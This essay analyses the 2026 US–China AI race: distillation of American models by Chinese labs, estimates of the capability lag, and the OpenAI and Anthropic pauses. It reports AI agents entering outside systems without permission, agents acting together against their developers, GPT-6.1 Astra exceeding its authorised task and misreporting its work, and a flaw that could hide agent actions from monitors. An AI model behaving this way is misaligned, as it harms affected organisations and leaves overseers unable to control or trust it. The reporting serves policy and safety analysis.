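In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thinks that distillation clearly contributed to K3 but was nowhere near the whole explanation. K3 was also the largest open model yet, and its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's general index was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. If K3 had depended on a sudden influx of stolen reasoning, it should have scored above that trend. However, a steady supply of distilled data could be part of the trend.

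### What happened when Anthropic blocked it

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and that its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. It says the safeguards also meant turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

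The laboratories seem to have turned to other companies' models for distillation. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* recounts a late October report by The Information that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra. Sources said that Anthropic's defences had pushed the laboratories towards OpenAI. Reuters' source later said that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as well. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published records that would prove the Astra claims.

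K3.1 Pro appeared 50 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra, and it outscored Astra on one general index. If the report is true, a follower can use a new model's outputs very quickly. Moonshot must also have added something of its own, because a model that only copies another has no obvious way to surpass it.

One company's safeguards can therefore slow a rival without stopping it, as long as another company sells a strong model with weaker protection. Z.ai's delay in November is consistent with several American companies having improved their defences by then. But this is evidence from a single model, and one source said distillation safeguards were only part of the reason for the delay.

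### How long the lag is

Published estimates appear to show Chinese models catching up until the summer and falling behind again in the autumn:

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag | Type of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | UK AISI | Hacking skills of open and closed models | 6–10 months | Based on tests |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking skills of open and closed models | 4–7 months | Based on tests |
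| July 2026 | Epoch's general index | K3 and earlier Chinese models | On the existing trend; no figure in months | Preliminary score |
| July 2026 | thezvi | K3 and the best closed models overall | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Personal judgement |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3–6 months | Published estimate |
| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months | Comparison of two models |
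| Late November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models | Up to 9 months | Journalist's projection |

Only AISI's two estimates compare the same thing at different dates. They suggest that the lag in hacking skills narrowed from a midpoint of 8 months to 5.5, though an unchanged lag of six or seven months would fit both ranges. The estimates cover open models from any country, but the strongest ones were mostly Chinese. If the length of security tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, even a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks about two to three times as long as open models can.

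It is doubtful that the gap in general ability is narrowing. Qian notes that Epoch's index has consistently shown Chinese models months behind, and K3 didn't break the pattern.

The claim that the gap widened has even less support. Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and Epoch's of six to seven don't establish a trend, because Mozilla compared open models as a group with the frontier, while Epoch compared one Chinese model with one American model. The nine months in Tom's Hardware is a projection of what might happen if distillation became harder, not a measurement.

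The date of an estimate also matters, because the lag grows every day until the follower releases a new model. Suppose a Chinese model matches five-month-old American models at release. If its successor takes six months, the lag reaches 11 months before the next release and averages 8. If the successor takes a year and also arrives five months behind, the lag reaches 17 months and averages 11. Moonshot's feared delay could therefore add about three months to its average lag, though an interim model like K3.1 Pro would reduce this.

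K3.1 Pro's 18-point deficit on Artificial Analysis's index in late November came partly from changes to the index and partly from the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. GLM-5.5 was at most a few weeks late by then. The Chinese delays may widen the lag in 2027, but they can't have caused much of the gap in November.

Nobody can yet separate the effects of chips, distillation safeguards, shortage of money and the difficulty of training larger models. They also interact, since a laboratory that can't distil reasoning data needs more chips to produce its own. The licence deadline in February may help. If Washington lets Moonshot keep its rented chips and K4 is still late, the chip rule can't be the main reason. A strong new DeepSeek model trained on Huawei chips would also be useful evidence, because it would show that losing access to Nvidia's chips harms a laboratory less than Moonshot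 fears.

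## The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses of 2026 and the cost of delay

Shortages slowed some Chinese laboratories in the autumn of 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately paused some of their own work because AI agents they were training or testing had entered outside computer systems without permission.

News reports used the word "pause" for two different decisions. One was a training pause, in which a developer stops improving a model. The other was a release delay, in which a developer holds back a finished model but can keep working on the next one.

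| Company | What stopped | Kind | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of the latest models intended for release | Training pause | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Training pause | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Release delay | Length unknown; rollout began on 3 September |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training | Training pause | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
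| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Training pause | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled release | Planned for October |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the reward for each attempt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the two weeks to better isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI says the pause "did not halt all research". The company was still holding back some smaller experiments when the largest run restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

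OpenAI had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing progress on its own model for that reason. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, but that model was already finished. In February, Anthropic had weakened its earlier commitment to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control.

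In mid-August, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. It is unclear exactly when all of that work restarted. Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 in November.

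OpenAI's September pause was shorter than the one in August but covered more. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and fixing flaws that its own agents had found while testing its defences.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it sometimes exceeded its authorised task and misreported what it had done. A different model had caused the September incident, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra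 Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI wanted a model that wouldn't give up on hard tasks, and a more persistent model is also more likely to exceed its limits.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If that model did what customers had expected from GPT-6.1, they waited two to six weeks longer than planned.

### A two-month stop with a six-month lead

The effect of a pause on the competition depends on what the follower can do without the leader. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and stops for two months. The example rests on these assumptions:

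- Each side normally gains one month of capability per month.
- The leader stops all development during a training pause, then resumes at its old speed.
- A follower that learns from the leader's outputs gets half its progress from new ones, and loses that half as soon as they stop arriving.
- Before the pause, the leader released its models as soon as it finished them.

| What the leader does | Follower | Actual lead afterwards | Lead in released models |
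|---|---|---|---|
| Stops training | Independent | 4 months | 4 months |
| Stops training | Learns from the leader | 5 months | 5 months |
| Keeps training, delays release | Independent | 6 months | 4 months |
| Keeps training, delays release | Learns from the leader | 7 months | 5 months |

If s is the share of the follower's progress that depends on new outputs, a training pause of p months reduces a lead of L months to

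L − p(1 − s)

With a lead of six months, a two-month pause and s at one half, that is 6 − 2 × 0.5, or five months.

Delaying a release reduces the leader's sales but not its capability, at least until the lost income reduces what it can spend on chips. A delay can even increase the leader's actual lead, because the follower has less to copy. However, an outsider who tests only released models couldn't tell whether the leader had stopped training or only delayed a release.

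The third assumption is the weakest. A follower six months behind can still learn from the leader's existing models, so a two-month pause may hardly slow it at first.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones. It uses the cycling term "drafting" for everything they gain by following, including distillation, buying training data more cheaply a few months later, and reading about techniques that others have already shown to work. Chinese models trail American ones by about six or seven months, and the article estimates that they would trail by 13 or 14 without drafting.

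Much of this estimate comes from the think tank IFP. IFP starts with an American advantage of about 16 times in computing power, which on past trends should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months. These figures describe the size of the gap, while s measures the share of each month's progress that drafting supplies, so they don't show that s is one half.

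The starting ratio is also uncertain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. With that ratio, IFP's method would give a lead of about ten months instead of 13, if the lead grows with the logarithm of computing power.

OpenAI's training pauses in August and September lasted a total of 25 days. Even if the company had stopped all its work and Chinese laboratories had needed nothing from it, OpenAI would have lost only about an eighth of a lead of six or seven months. The larger training run was delayed longer, but other work continued meanwhile. The loss to the United States could also be smaller than the loss to OpenAI, because the national lead depends on whichever American laboratory is ahead.

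Still, a delay can set a developer back more than the 2% rise in training costs that Astral Codex Ten assumed for safety rules. The blog treats a tenfold advantage in computing power as a lead of one to two years. On the same logarithmic assumption, the 2% rise would shorten that lead by only three to six days, while a full stop of 25 days would shorten it by at least four times as much.

### The lead as a limit on slowing down

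In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors, and OpenAI's July incident showed how a large group of agents could act together against its developers' wishes. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

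He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thinks that researchers could use the time well. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
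2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. But he accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them, so he wants to make that lead as large as possible. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he would do this through chip controls, action against distillation and tighter security. IFP also recommends extending the lead to give the US more time to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research.

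Amodei needs to widen the lead because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and he puts the current lead at only six or seven months. Democracies couldn't gain that much time on their own by using it up. If they could stop all drafting, and ChinaTalk's estimate is right, they would have just over a year. Beyond that, Amodei's plan depends on Chinese cooperation or on further gains in computing power.

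Parrack is more optimistic because he measures the American advantage in chips. He defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed, perhaps by capping the chips a laboratory uses for it, while continuing to sell AI. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then match the Chinese laboratory's research speed with about 29% of its chips and use the rest for safety and customers.

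An advantage in chips is a better reason than a lead of a few months to think a country can slow down without falling behind, since pausing doesn't use up chips. But the case would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies couldn't pool theirs, and Parrack considers both possibilities.

### Qian's objection

Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. American policies imply that it should always be larger. Export controls and action against distillation are supposed to make a slowdown safe, but without a target, people can always ask for a little more of both before any slowdown begins.

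David Sacks's version of the argument fits this pattern. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". This argument against slowing down doesn't depend on the size of the lead, because every month would still count if the lead were 12 or 24 months.

Qian thinks the fear that researchers will return to China is one of those that keep raising the demand. But 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. People also worry that China has more data, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and laboratories in both countries train largely on the same internet.

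Qian's objection doesn't refute Amodei, who could answer it by naming in advance the lead at which laboratories should slow down. For example, he might propose that they slow down by up to two months whenever independent tests show a lead of more than six months. People would then argue about the tests, but a large enough lead would at least result in a slowdown.

### The view that slowing concedes the race

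President Trump rejected a slowdown. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he stressed the importance of keeping the lead over China and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Leavy (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Trump's instinct is right.

If being first gives a permanent advantage, even a small risk of coming second is very serious. But a small risk of losing control of the technology is then serious too, because the company that builds the most powerful system first will also face its dangers first. Anyone making this argument also has to specify the length of the delay, because two weeks would affect a six-month lead far less than two years would.

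The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that treats the contest as a game between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the other side speeds up to catch up. The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei's plan assumes this outcome and aims to prevent it by limiting China's access to chips. In the model, however, the follower slows down if its fear of a catastrophe grows, so sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing might achieve more than Amodei expects. The model only shows what follows from its assumptions, and little is known about how China's leaders rate the danger.

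The same preprint finds that a larger prize for the winner leaves less room for an agreement. Trump's and Bessent's remarks make the prize as large as possible. Amodei's wish to widen the lead may have a similar effect in Beijing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's essay as an attempt "to curb China’s Al development".

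Checking an agreement would be hard even if both sides wanted one. Amodei compares a limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Evaluators working inside the laboratories could tell the difference, but Chinese laboratories would have to let them in.

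### What the delays cost

OpenAI says that securing its research systems came at "great cost" and delayed frontier research. Its monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Unlike a two-week pause, this overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does.

The company hasn't published how much it lost in sales by delaying one model and cancelling another. Some customers may have bought from Anthropic or Google, and others probably kept using the models they had. ChinaTalk argues that the revenue American laboratories would lose in a slowdown wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. The pauses also didn't start the move to Chinese open models, which AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* attributes to price.

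OpenAI's caution also hindered defenders. When Astra launched, only a small group of testers could use its advanced security capabilities. OpenAI warned that its filters might interrupt legitimate work for everyone else, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A defender whose request is refused has a reason to try an open Chinese model, as Hugging Face did.

### What going ahead can cost

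By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Each then had to find out what had happened to its systems. Some were public bodies, including government agencies in the US and Australia, whose trust OpenAI will need if it wants to sell to governments. Nobody has put a figure on this damage, so it is easy to leave out of a comparison with lost sales.

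A recall can also last longer than a pause. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June. OpenAI's training pause in September lasted 11 days, and its customers could still use Astra throughout. A longer review before release might have found the weakness that prompted the order, but it might also have missed it.

Parrack argues that a steadier pace may not slow a laboratory down overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a laboratory that avoided them by moving more carefully could progress just as fast. This is plausible, but it depends on more care having been enough to prevent the incidents. The September incident happened only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter controls.

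The August work still seems to have helped. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI had said in August that, for the most serious alerts, its teams should pause suspicious activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It is unclear whether this alert was one of them.

The evidence on whether the delay made Astra itself safer is mixed. In OpenAI's tests of requests designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its own simulations. A model that behaves well in its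 developer's tests can still behave badly in someone else's, which is a good reason to give outsiders time to test it.

The September pause also helped people outside OpenAI. While testing its defences, the company found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards on released products, but the two groups had not verified this.

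### Whether American laboratories lost ground

Chinese models had trailed by about seven months on average, and in December 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months. The two estimates may be based on different tests, but they aren't evidence that China closed much of the gap after the pauses.

In late October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on one ranking, Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI had planned to have GPT-6.1 on sale by the end of that month but cancelled the release, which may well be why its flagship trailed a Chinese open-weight model for about three weeks, until GPT-6.2 arrived. Other American models stayed ahead of Moonshot's throughout.

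Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, the month of the pause, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited by NDTV. NDTV puts the leading American laboratories' total at 10 to 12 or more. Both totals are poor measures of progress, because a company can launch several small variants at once and the companies must have done most of the work on these models before September.

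None of this isolates the effect of the pauses. A loss of 25 days is smaller than the uncertainty in the lag, which is at least a month. Anthropic tightened its safeguards against distillation in October, and Washington restricted rented chips in November, so Chinese laboratories faced new obstacles soon after OpenAI resumed training. Artificial Analysis also changed its index during the autumn. Outsiders see only released models, so they can't tell how much capability a laboratory lost during a pause and how much it had but hadn't released.

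Comparing OpenAI with an American laboratory that kept training would remove some of these problems, because both would have faced the same chip rules and tests. But laboratories differ in computing power and release timing. GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on SemiAnalysis's GDPx benchmark in late November, eight weeks after OpenAI resumed training. Without the pause, OpenAI might have reached that score in October, or another incident might have stopped its training for longer.
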